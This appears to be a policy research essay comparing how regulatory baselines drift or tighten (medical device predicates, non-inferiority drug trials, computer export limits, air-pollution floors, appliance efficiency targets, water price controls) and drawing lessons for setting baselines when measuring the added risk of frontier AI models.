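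If manufacturers followed this advice, they would compare new devices with the better predicates rather than with any legal one, and the baseline could rise as devices improved. But the guidance is not binding and doesn't change the legal test, so a manufacturer could still use a predicate with a poor record. The FDA has also been slow to finish it. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "Under Construction", a category for documents the FDA intends to develop as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 concern AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

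### Non-inferiority trials and biocreep

When a disease already has an effective treatment, testing a new drug against a placebo may be unethical, because some patients would go without the treatment. A non-inferiority trial compares the new drug with the current one instead. The researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the new drug may be, and it passes if the results rule out a larger difference. A slightly weaker drug can be worth having if it has other advantages, such as fewer side effects.

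In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe biocreep as a cycle in which the weaker drug repeatedly becomes the comparator for the next non-inferiority trial and efficacy degrades over time.

Suppose an infection clears up in 40% of patients on a placebo and 80% of patients on drug A. The effect of A is then 40 percentage points. If each new drug has to keep only half of its comparator's effect, the smallest effect the rule allows after n generations is:

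Eₙ = E₀ × (1/2)ⁿ

If E₀ is 40 points, drug B may have an effect of 20 points, drug C 10 and drug D 5. The result depends heavily on how the researchers set the margin for later drugs. The table shows the lowest cure rate that each of three possible rules allows.

| Drug | Keep half of the previous drug's effect | Lose at most 20 points against the previous drug | Keep half of A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
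| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 45% | 20% | 60% |

B faces the same standard under all three rules. If researchers keep reusing the 20-point margin, C may be no better than a placebo and D may be harmful. If they recalculate the margin from the drug used in each new comparison, the drugs never become worse than a placebo, but D is barely better than one. Of the three rules, only tying the margin to A's original effect stops the decline.

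These are the worst cases the rules allow, and they are unlikely. A drug that is worse by exactly the margin usually has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, so the chance that B, C and D would all pass at the limit is 0.025³, or about 1 in 64,000.

Milder creep is much more likely. Suppose each trial is large enough to give a drug as good as its comparator a 90% chance of passing, and each new drug loses a quarter of its comparator's effect. Each drug then has about a 37% chance of passing, and all three pass about 5% of the time. The third drug has only 42% of A's effect. This calculation assumes each new drug is worse than the last. New drugs may often be better, which would push efficacy back up.

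Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of such trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010). They varied factors such as the choice of comparator and the mix of good and bad new drugs, and found that biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, drug A's effect might fall from 40 points to 20 as bacteria become resistant to it. A drug that does nothing could then pass with a margin of 20 points, which used to preserve half of drug A's effect.

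Poorly run trials also make creep more likely. If patients assigned to one drug end up taking the other, the two groups' results become more alike, which helps a weak drug to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. With a 10% chance of wrong acceptance, the chance of three successive wrong acceptances at the limit would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 64,000. In an ordinary trial, which tries to show that a drug is better, the same problem usually counts against the drug. *Through the looking glass* points out more generally that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check to reveal when it cannot tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

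*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin does not, on average, protect against a loss of effect. It also points to an incentive to choose wide margins, since narrow ones require larger, slower and more expensive trials. These findings are compatible with the simulations, because a margin that offers little protection may still cause little creep if most drugs that companies bring to trial are about as good as existing ones.

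### How drug regulators limit the creep

US and European regulators use two tests to set the margin. The first is meant to preserve part of the comparator's effect, typically at least half. The second limits the margin to a difference that would be clinically acceptable, given the new drug's other advantages. Regulators apply the narrower margin, so a drug for a deadly disease may have to keep much more than half of the comparator's effect.

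There must be good evidence of the comparator's own effect. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the original comparator's placebo-controlled trials. A margin based only on a later comparison between two drugs can hide a small loss of efficacy in each generation. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) adds that researchers usually learn little from comparing two new treatments that both lack much supporting evidence.

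*COVID-19 vaccine trials* works through an example in which the comparator vaccine prevented an estimated 60% of cases in its placebo-controlled trial, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 50%. It uses the cautious figure of 50% to calculate that a new vaccine's rate of disease may be at most 1.415 times the comparator's. The same method would have allowed a ratio of about 1.58 if it had used 60%. If the comparator really prevents 60% of cases, a vaccine at the stricter limit would still prevent about 43%. The stricter limit requires a larger trial, with 355 cases of disease needed for a 90% chance of passing a vaccine just as good as the comparator.

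Another safeguard is a placebo group, which the European Medicines Agency has suggested adding wherever possible so that researchers can compare both drugs with placebo. This may be unethical if the disease has a life-saving treatment. Researchers can sometimes avoid the chain of comparisons altogether. To find out how short a course of treatment can be, they could test 8 weeks against 10 and then 6 against 8, with the standard slipping each time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead compares all the lengths in a single trial, which removes the opportunity for creep.

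### Export limits on powerful computers

The US government has long restricted exports of computers that could help other countries design weapons, break codes or manage a battle. In the 1990s, it measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for machines above a certain figure. From 1996, that figure depended on which of four tiers the destination was in. The first tier was for close allies, and the third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The fourth included Iran and North Korea, for which the government normally refused a licence.

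The figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress. Those from 1996 onward apply to the third tier, and most of the dates are announcement dates.

| Date | Licence limit in MTOPS | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Before the tiers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Before the tiers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military users |
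| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | |

Every change in the table was an increase. From 1996 to 2002, the limit rose 27-fold for civilian users, doubling about every 15 months, and 95-fold for military users.

The main reason was foreign availability. The argument was that if a Chinese laboratory could buy a similar machine from another country, an American ban would cost American companies sales without stopping the laboratory from getting one. In 1995, a Stanford study commissioned by the government concluded that computing power was spreading so quickly that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that exceeded the limit.

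This argument is strong at the lower end of the range. By 2001, a new desktop computer performed at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the 1994 limit would have covered office equipment. No government could have kept such machines out of China. The old limits also had little to do with the minimum computing power needed to develop weapons. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS computer, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. More computing power mainly helped countries build smaller, more sophisticated weapons or, if they had data from earlier nuclear tests, replace some tests with simulations.

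### Was raising the limits drift?

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), repeatedly objected to how the government reached its decisions. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the government relaxed the rules in 1996 before working out how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. GAO called the Stanford study a key element in that decision and found two significant limitations in it.

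Congress then required the President to justify any increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government. The justification had to cover foreign availability, the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed the July 1999 justification and found that it met only the first two requirements, omitting the effect on national security. In August 2002, GAO found that the justification for raising the level from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS had again focused on availability.

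The 2002 increase shows how closely the limit had come to follow the market. The government expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to become widely available early that year. A popular version of these servers was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. According to IT World Canada, GAO concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified" and relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, which represented companies that wanted to sell the machines.

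Foreign availability was also partly a result of American policy. In 1993, the United States decided to raise the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the other main supplier, objected that the decision was unilateral and went only to 1,500, which made its limit the stricter of the two. In December 2000, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, raised their reporting threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS to match American rules. When one country justifies raising its limit by pointing to other countries, it can therefore lead them to relax theirs.

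Foreign computers do not always seem to have been a good substitute for American ones. After the United States refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM machines for a nuclear weapons centre. It would have had little reason to do so if it could easily have bought equally good computers elsewhere.

However, the growth in the numbers overstates how much the policy loosened. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all called for dropping MTOPS because it no longer measured real computing power well. That January, President Clinton supported abolishing the computer controls altogether and kept them only because the law required it. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. The government eventually replaced it with weighted teraflops,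 which it considered more accurate. When GAO described the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006, widespread foreign availability was again part of the justification.

Raising the limits was probably right for desktops and small servers, which the government could no longer control. The case is weaker for the largest machines, since American companies led the market and Japan had been willing to cooperate. The government might have delayed buyers of those machines, but it never properly estimated what the delay was worth. Foreign availability can show that a restriction no longer works without showing that the restricted machine has become harmless.

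### Why the amount of slippage differs

In all three regimes, officials could approve a long series of reasonable steps without anyone having to assess their combined effect. That effect depended partly on whether the steps could go in both directions. A new hip implant or antibiotic may be better than the old one, and one good product can make up for several slightly worse ones if it becomes the next comparator. Computers only became faster and cheaper, so a limit based on availability could rise but hardly fall. A cap on AI capabilities that follows the best available model is closer to the computer limits in this respect.

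The regimes also differed in whether anyone could measure the total change. Drug researchers can compare every generation of drugs with the same baseline, a placebo, as long as they can still run placebo trials or rely on data from old ones. Device regulators have no such baseline, and it took national patient registries to reveal how badly the ASR XL performed. For computers, the government could have listed the military uses it wanted to prevent and the performance each required, then checked every increase in the export limit against that list. GAO found that the government had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level.

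Some mistakes were also easier to correct than others. The FDA can remove a device from the market and so bar its use as a predicate, although patients who already have the implant may need surgery. A drug regulator can require a new trial against a better comparator. An exported computer is much harder to get back. American officials recovered one that had reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997, but in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported machines, including some that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

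## Regimes where comparison with the best performer raised standards

Under 510(k), a manufacturer can compare its device with almost any predicate that is still legal. Some regulators instead choose the comparison themselves and pick the best performers, such as the cleanest factories or the most efficient refrigerator. The US rules on hazardous air pollutants, Japan's efficiency targets for appliances and Britain's price controls for water companies all work this way. All three have made weak performers improve, though each has also stalled or gone backwards at some point.

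### Hazardous air pollutants in the United States

In 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions of pollutants such as mercury and arsenic from each category of large source, for example cement kilns or industrial boilers. EPA sets the limits, but they can't be weaker than a minimum known as the floor, which depends on what the cleanest sources already achieve. The U.S. Code defines it as follows:

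- For existing sources, the floor is the average emission limitation achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of those EPA has data on.
- If a category has fewer than 30 sources, the floor for existing ones is the average of the best five.
- For new sources, the floor is the emission control that the best-controlled similar source achieves in practice.

According to EPA (2015), staff calculate the limit by ranking existing sources, partly with questionnaire data, and averaging the top 12 percent. Plants can then meet the limit with any equipment they choose.

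Suppose a category has 50 plants. The top 12 percent is six plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. The floor is 4 grams for existing plants and 2 grams for new ones. If the other 44 plants emit 20 grams on average, compliance cuts the category's average from about 18 grams to just under 4. Almost all of the reduction comes from those 44 plants, but two of the six best performers also have to improve.

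If EPA repeated the calculation once every plant had complied, the best six would emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 grams, and the floor would fall to 3.5. Further rounds would bring it closer to 2 grams but never below, unless the best plant improved. However, the law doesn't call for recalculating the floor. Its review clause only requires EPA to review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of new practices and technologies.

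EPA does not consider cost when it sets the floor, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). It considers cost only when deciding whether to go beyond the floor. Companies that want a looser limit therefore have a strong reason to argue about how EPA calculates the floor, and environmental groups have a strong reason to watch the calculation.

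*Cement Kiln* was about such a calculation, which a later D.C. Circuit opinion on brick kilns recounts. EPA identified the best 12 percent of sources, found the control technology that the median source among them used, and set the limit at the level of the worst source using that technology. In the example above, if the median plant uses a certain filter and the dirtiest plant with the same filter emits 12 grams, the limit becomes 12 grams instead of 4. This put the limit close to a weakest-performer baseline, even though EPA had started from the best performers. The court rejected the method because a plant's emissions depend on more than its equipment, so the results didn't reflect what the best performers actually achieved.

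The margin added to a limit can also cancel the effect of comparing plants with the best performers. EPA adds this margin because emissions vary from day to day, and even the best plants could otherwise break a limit based on their own results. NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air pollution agencies, checked the calculations for a proposed boiler rule and found that the averages were generally correct to within a few percent but the margins were generally too large. In most subcategories, the floor for new boilers was looser than the floor for existing ones, although *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland 2002) describes the new-source floor as more stringent by definition. For example, if the best boiler emits 2 grams and gets a margin of 5, while the top group averages 4 grams and gets a margin of 2, the floor is 7 grams for new boilers and 6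 for existing ones.

Matching the cleanest plants may still leave people nearby at risk, so Congress added a fixed standard. Within eight years of setting a limit, EPA must consider the risk that remains. If emissions of a carcinogen still give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA must issue a further standard.

The rules for coal-fired power plants show how easily a later improvement can be lost. EPA issued them in 2012, tightened them in 2024, and then reinstated the 2012 standards. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, explains that the 2024 rule set a stricter limit on filterable particles and required continuous monitoring to check compliance with it. EPA regulates these particles as a way to control toxic metals such as arsenic and lead. The particle limit fell from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds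 per million British thermal units. The mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, fell from 4 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units, matching the limit for most other coal plants.

In February 2026, EPA repealed all three changes. The American Public Power Association reports that EPA cited cost-effectiveness, technical feasibility and low remaining risk. EPA (2026) expects the repeal to save $670 million in compliance costs. According to Industrial Info Resources' *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Biden-Era Amendments to MATS Rule*, power plants will be allowed to emit about 8.2 tons of mercury in 2035, compared with 6.7 tons under the 2024 rule. The 2012 limits remain in force. But EPA reversed a discretionary improvement partly on grounds of cost, which Congress had barred it from considering when setting the floor.

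These figures are permitted emissions. It is harder to say how much pollution the rules have prevented, because coal plants close for other reasons, such as cheap gas, and those closures lower emissions whatever the limit is. The rules may also contribute to closures. An industry group quoted by Reilly, in *Trump spares power plants from mercury emissions clampdown*, argued that the 2024 version would have helped speed up closures.

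### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan has based its energy-efficiency targets on the best product on the market. Before that, officials chose targets after considering information from manufacturers, according to the government's handbook, *Top Runner Program* (Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, 2015). The agency thought this method could save less energy than expected because it left so much to the manufacturers' discretion.

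Under Top Runner, a working group defines a product category and a way of measuring efficiency. With industry's help, it then measures all the products on the market and finds the most efficient. It sets the target at that product's level, or may set it higher if it expects the technology to improve. Manufacturers get three to ten years to comply, depending on how long they need to develop new products.

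The category matters because a small television uses less electricity than a large one. If the target for all sets up to 21 inches were based on a 15-inch set, manufacturers might have to stop making the larger ones. So the working group uses a formula that allows more electricity for a bigger screen. The group also ignores some unusual products, including those a company probably sells below cost to improve its image and those that use a rare technology with an uncertain future.

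The programme is mandatory for companies above a certain size. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* gives the threshold for cars and refrigerators as 2,000 units made or imported a year. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* reports that the government can name companies that miss their targets and issue them recommendations, orders and fines.

The table shows the efficiency gains the government expected when it set the targets and the gains manufacturers achieved. The first-round figures come from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), by Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ), and the second-round figures come from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

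| Product | Period | Expected gain | Achieved gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Refrigerators easily beat the forecast in both rounds. Air conditioners fell short in the second round, perhaps because manufacturers had already made the easier improvements. Even so, APEC shows that the average yearly consumption of a common size of air conditioner fell from 1,492 to 837 kilowatt-hours between the mid-1990s and about 2020.

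According to the handbook, every product category exceeded expectations, but in its own table only 22 of the 26 results were above the forecast. One equalled it and three fell short. In seven cases the gain was more than double the forecast. These results are impressive, but they also suggest that the forecasts were too cautious, and some of these products would have become more efficient without any targets. Without a similar country that lacked the programme to compare with, it's hard to say how much of the gain Top Runner caused.

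A company passes if its sales-weighted average in a category meets the target. IEA's *Top Runner Programme* explains that this lets the company keep selling some less efficient products. If the target for a type of refrigerator is 300 kilowatt-hours a year, a company could sell 60% of its units at 270 and 40% at 345. Averaging works for electricity because savings on one refrigerator make up for waste on another. It would work badly for safeguards on AI models, since an attacker can choose the company's least protected model.

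### Price controls for British water companies

Water companies in England and Wales are regional monopolies, so customers can't leave an inefficient one. Every five years, the regulator Ofwat decides how much revenue each company may collect, comparing the companies' costs to estimate what an efficient one would need. Its catch-up challenge requires inefficient companies to approach the costs of their more efficient peers. It also sets a frontier shift, the further improvement it expects even from the most efficient companies.

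Five of the 16 companies rejected Ofwat's decision for 2025 to 2030, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to make a new one for them. In its *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026), the CMA kept Ofwat's catch-up target, the upper quartile, which is three quarters of the way up the ranking from least to most efficient. It set the frontier shift at 0.7% a year, compared with Ofwat's 1.0% and the 0.5% to 0.8% the companies had requested.

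For example, a company might spend £110 million a year on services that an upper-quartile company could provide for £100 million. Catching up cuts its allowance by £10 million. Leaving inflation aside, a frontier shift of 0.7% a year then lowers the allowance to about £96.5 million after five years, and a shift of 1.0% a year to about £95.1 million. For this company, catching up lowers the allowance much more than the frontier shift does. A company that has already caught up faces only the frontier shift.

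The size of the frontier shift was disputed partly because the frontier may have almost stopped moving. The CMA's provisional decision cites estimates by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the companies' advisers had put forward, that water companies' productivity grew by 3.2% a year from 1994 to 2008 but by only 0.1% a year from 2009 to 2017. The CMA's own estimates for 2013 to 2024, in *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026), range from an average fall of 1.23% a year to an average rise of 0.31% a year, depending on the service and the model. The CMA gave these estimates less weight in its final decision than in its provisional one.

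Ofwat objected that productivity figures based on the volume of water delivered miss most of what recent investment was for, such as a cleaner environment. The Frontier Economics estimates did adjust for quality, however. In response to the provisional decision, Ofwat also argued that a shift of 0.7% could leave customers paying for inefficiency and weaken the incentive to innovate.

I think the companies had the better evidence about the past, but that evidence doesn't establish what they could achieve in future. Comparing companies can show that a laggard could do better, because another company already does, but the leader has no better company to be compared with, so the regulator has to forecast how much it could improve. If the forecast is too low, customers pay too much, and if it's too high, companies may lack the money to maintain their pipes.

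A parliamentary committee concluded in 2023 that Ofwat had kept bills low at the expense of investment. Ofwat denies that the industry has underinvested, and the CMA found a lack of robust evidence about the condition of the companies' assets. Regulators had compared costs in great detail but had poorer data on the assets the spending was supposed to maintain. An AI rule could have the same problem if it compared how well models resist jailbreaks but not how well developers protect the weights.

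### Railways and nuclear power

Some safety rules compare a new system with existing ones without requiring improvement. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a railway's current signalling would lead to one serious accident every 50 years, its replacement can have the same accident rate but not a higher one. The standard rises only if someone chooses to build a safer system and regulators then use that system as the next reference.

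On paper, 510(k) and the railway principle both require a new product to be at least as safe as the one it is compared with. The railway principle should protect better against decline because the comparison is with the state of the art, whereas a device manufacturer can choose an old or mediocre product. The railway principle still depends on regulators being able to measure the safety of both the new system and the existing one.

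German nuclear law goes further and doesn't tie the standard to any existing plant. An operator can get a licence only if it has taken the precautions necessary under the "state of science and technology". In the Kalkar reactor case in 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court explained how this standard differs from two weaker ones in German law. "Generally recognised rules of technology" refers to what most practitioners accept and do. The "state of technology" refers to the most advanced methods, even if they are not yet common. The "state of science and technology" requires precautions that match the latest scientific knowledge. If nobody can yet build what that knowledge shows to be necessary, the authorities have to refuse the licence.

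A new discovery about a danger is enough to tighten such a standard, even when the best operator has stopped improving. An AI developer under a similar rule could not defend a release by showing that no competitor had better safeguards.

Someone still has to decide what the science shows, and experts may disagree. The court accepted that judges and authorities would have to fill in the details, and thought an open phrase would protect people better than fixed rules that could become outdated. It also held that citizens have to accept the risks that practical reason cannot exclude. A phrase like this is probably harder to apply to AI than to reactors, since there is less agreement about how AI systems fail.

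### When success raises the next target

A company that expects regulators to turn its best result into its next target has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a water company could save £10 million before the next price review. If the regulator based the next target only on the company's own costs, the saving might reduce its allowance by £3 million a year for five years. The company would gain £10 million now and lose £15 million later, so it would do better not to make the saving.

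If the regulator used the average of 16 companies instead, one company's saving would reduce the allowance by only a sixteenth as much, or a little under £1 million over the five years, so the saving would be worth making. The Thames Investor Group used this argument in the CMA case. It said Ofwat had deliberately avoided looking at the industry's own efficiency gains when setting the frontier shift, for fear of creating perverse incentives. The group considered this fear exaggerated, because a company keeps the full benefit of its own improvement and moves the industry average only slightly.

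A rule based on the best performer gives the leader's result much more weight. The leader may still want to show what it can do, because the new target will usually cost its competitors more. Top Runner adds a reward by labelling products that meet the standard. But if several manufacturers expect the same technology to be expensive, they may all prefer to introduce it after the government has set the target. The low forecasts in Japan are consistent with manufacturers understating what they could achieve, but also with ordinary caution by officials.

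The US law also reduces the leader's influence by requiring EPA to leave out of its 12 percent any plant that only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a very strict limit for new plants in areas with polluted air. This avoids making everyone match a plant just fitted with the newest controls, but it also delays when those controls count.

Rewarding companies for ambitious promises can lead them to ask for less investment than they need. Ofwat cut the allowed returns of companies whose business plans it considered incomplete or not ambitious enough, and restored the returns if the plans improved. The UK government now intends to abolish this assessment to remove the incentive to ask for too little.

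The ratchet effect could be strong in AI because only a few companies develop frontier models. Averaging their safeguards would reduce each company's influence on the requirement much less than averaging 16 water companies does, and would let the weakest developers lower the requirement. A rule-writer could instead keep the best performer as the reference and have someone other than the developer test what the safeguards can withstand.

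### What the tightening depended on

In the three regimes that tightened, the measured quantity improves as companies get better at their work. This matters more than whether the quantity is a hazard or a safeguard. Emissions are a hazard limited by a ceiling, but better filters lower the baseline, and by the sign rule the ceiling falls with it. Dangerous AI capability, however, usually rises as developers get better at their work. An AI rule modelled on the Clean Air Act should therefore compare safeguards, even though the Act itself limits emissions.

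The reference also has to be well above the typical performer, though not necessarily the single best, since the top 12 percent and the upper quartile both put pressure on laggards. The railway principle, which requires only that there be no decline, does not by itself create that pressure. Japan offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because its government moved from targets based on manufacturers' information to targets based on the best product. However, it also covered more products and strengthened the law at about that time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the change of reference.

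Some compulsion also seems necessary, though it doesn't have to be severe. Top Runner relies partly on naming companies, and the law describes manufacturers' duty as an obligation to make efforts, but the government can also issue orders and impose fines. The FDA, however, can only recommend that manufacturers choose better predicates. AI companies' promises to match a competitor's better safeguards are similarly weak if the companies can withdraw them. Compulsion also has to apply to updates. Boiler rules that EPA issued in 2011 and amended in 2013 were still before the D.C. Circuit in 2016, and the power-plant rules lost their 2024 improvements before the next review was due.

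Measurement was only partly external in all three regimes, because the companies supplied much of the data. EPA sent them questionnaires, Japanese officials measured products with industry's help, and Ofwat used the water companies' own accounts. The regulators' main contribution was to choose a common method and make the comparison themselves. For AI safeguards, AISI and FAR.AI have already gone further by attacking several developers' models directly. Their tests could provide the best-performer baseline that a rule needs if developers give them access and the testers repeat the attacks as attack methods improve.

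## Choosing the baseline for an AI model's added risk

A rule about safeguards can compare every developer with the best performer, but the risk a new model adds has no such obvious reference point. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide the options into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and is normally fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it normally changes over time.

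The term "pre-AI" is imprecise. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the technology available in December 2023 includes a capable chatbot, unlike that of 2021. A rule with a fixed baseline should give a full date and specify whether the baseline includes the AI models available then.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes "static historical standards", which stay the same whatever happens elsewhere, from "marginal risk assessments", which measure what a model adds to what is already possible. The names can mislead, because a comparison with the models of 2023 also measures marginal risk.

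### One test result, four baselines

Suppose testers give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. 50% of the novices succeed when they use a new model with its safeguards switched off. The testers also measure how many succeed with four other sets of tools. To turn success rates into risk, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone attempts an attack, and that the attempt is as likely to succeed as a novice in the test. The rule lets a new model add at most 15 percentage points to the success rate.

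| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Added success | Added yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 8% | 42 points | 0.84 points | Fails |
| Best models of 2023 | 12% | 38 points | 0.76 points | Fails |
| Best models of last year | 30% | 20 points | 0.40 points | Fails |
| Best open-weight model today | 42% | 8 points | 0.16 points | Passes |

The yearly chance of a successful attack using the new model is 1.0% in every row. The baseline changes only how much of that 1.0% counts as the new model's contribution.

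The developer could also describe the result as a 19% increase over the open-weight model or a 525% increase over internet search. The rule should therefore require absolute figures, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

They also point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers a smaller share of the total risk. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards, about the same as the old limits combined. A cap on one AI model's added risk also covers only part of the risk from AI, so a rule-writer should first decide how much risk all the models together may add.

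Moving baselines also make testing harder, because the differences are smaller. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 42-point difference between the model and internet search runs from about 31 to 53 points, all above the cap of 15, so the model clearly fails. For the 8-point difference between the model and the open-weight model, the interval runs from about −6 to 22, so the true difference could easily be above the cap. The testers would need about 760 people in each group to narrow this interval to 5 points either side.

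A developer could run a small study, find no statistically significant difference and wrongly conclude that the model adds no risk. The rule can prevent this by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval for the added risk to be below the cap, as non-inferiority trials do with their margins.

### What a moving baseline reveals

A moving baseline shows whether withholding a model would change anything. If the developer in the example withholds its model, attackers can still use the open-weight model and succeed 42% of the time. Withholding the new model therefore prevents an increase of 8 percentage points, while a comparison with 2023 would suggest 38. Withholding a useful model has drawbacks, so the smaller number is the relevant one for the decision.

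Similar reasoning sometimes appears in biosecurity. According to Williams and colleagues, if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen is harder to justify. But they note that, unlike AI companies, those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

A moving baseline can also account for changes unrelated to AI, and the Frontier Model Forum considers the failure to do so a weakness of static standards. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raises the success rate with internet search from 8% to 15%. Testers who still compare new models with the old 8% would attribute to AI the 7 percentage points that came from the equipment.

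A moving baseline should include only models that people can already obtain. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also count models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. For example, suppose added risk is capped at 15 points and two companies each have an unreleased model that would add 20. If each expects the other to release, both can conclude that their own model adds almost nothing, and both release. If they had compared their models only with those already available, neither could have justified a release.

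That restriction doesn't deal with a developer that ignores the rule. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an irresponsible company could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone else.

### What a frozen baseline reveals

A frozen baseline shows the total change since its date. In the example, models have added 38 points since 2023, although each may have added only a little to the one before. Alaga and Chen argue that shifting towards post-AI baselines can allow total risk to become unacceptable while every model looks safe on its own. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

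Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the related problem of a "shifting goalpost". As the tools available to everyone improve, each new model may appear to have the same effect as earlier ones, or even a smaller one, while its absolute capabilities become dangerous. According to the brief, those capabilities may call for a response from society. For instance, governments could require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would help even if no single developer could reduce the risk much by withholding its model.

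The main objection to frozen baselines is that every new model could eventually fail them. Suppose 40% of novices succeed with a company's new model. The model is less dangerous than the open-weight model that anyone can download, but it fails because it exceeds the 2023 baseline by 28 percentage points. If failing meant a ban, the rule would block a model that adds little or no risk, and the regulator would face pressure to abandon the rule. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that developers may be unable to keep to a static standard without industry-wide or international agreement.

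This is a good argument against using a distant baseline to ban models, but a weaker one against using it to require safeguards, because the company with the 40% model could still release it with strong protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which uses a 2021 baseline, works roughly this way.

### How current policies set the date

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biosafety thresholds had converged on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats "compared to other available resources". This wording has no date, so by default the baseline moves as the available resources change. Of the thresholds the Forum listed, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's named a year. Amazon's referred instead to "other publicly available research or tools".

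Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, still has a frozen baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, and the 2023 comparison is in a footnote to it.

The footnote matters if models replace the specialist gradually. Suppose a model released in 2025 could do half of the specialist's work and a new one can do all of it. The new model adds only half of the work when compared with the 2025 model, but nearly all of it when compared with the models of 2023, which is enough to cross the threshold.

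However, the footnote gives 2023 only as an example, and the policy's threshold for known weapons has no date. The 2025 version of that threshold compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic could make the current policy clearer by giving one date for both thresholds.

A past baseline isn't always stricter. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic defines this as a doubling of the earlier rate that plausibly results largely from automation. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power (a combination of more computing and better algorithms) by 9 each year. Doubling that rate means about 81-fold growth in a year, or two years' progress in one.

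In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic compares current progress with past progress, and in this case the overall rate is unchanged. A comparison with a present-day world without those tools would show a large effect. Anthropic chose past progress as the baseline because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. This baseline is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of how much AI research depends on AI.

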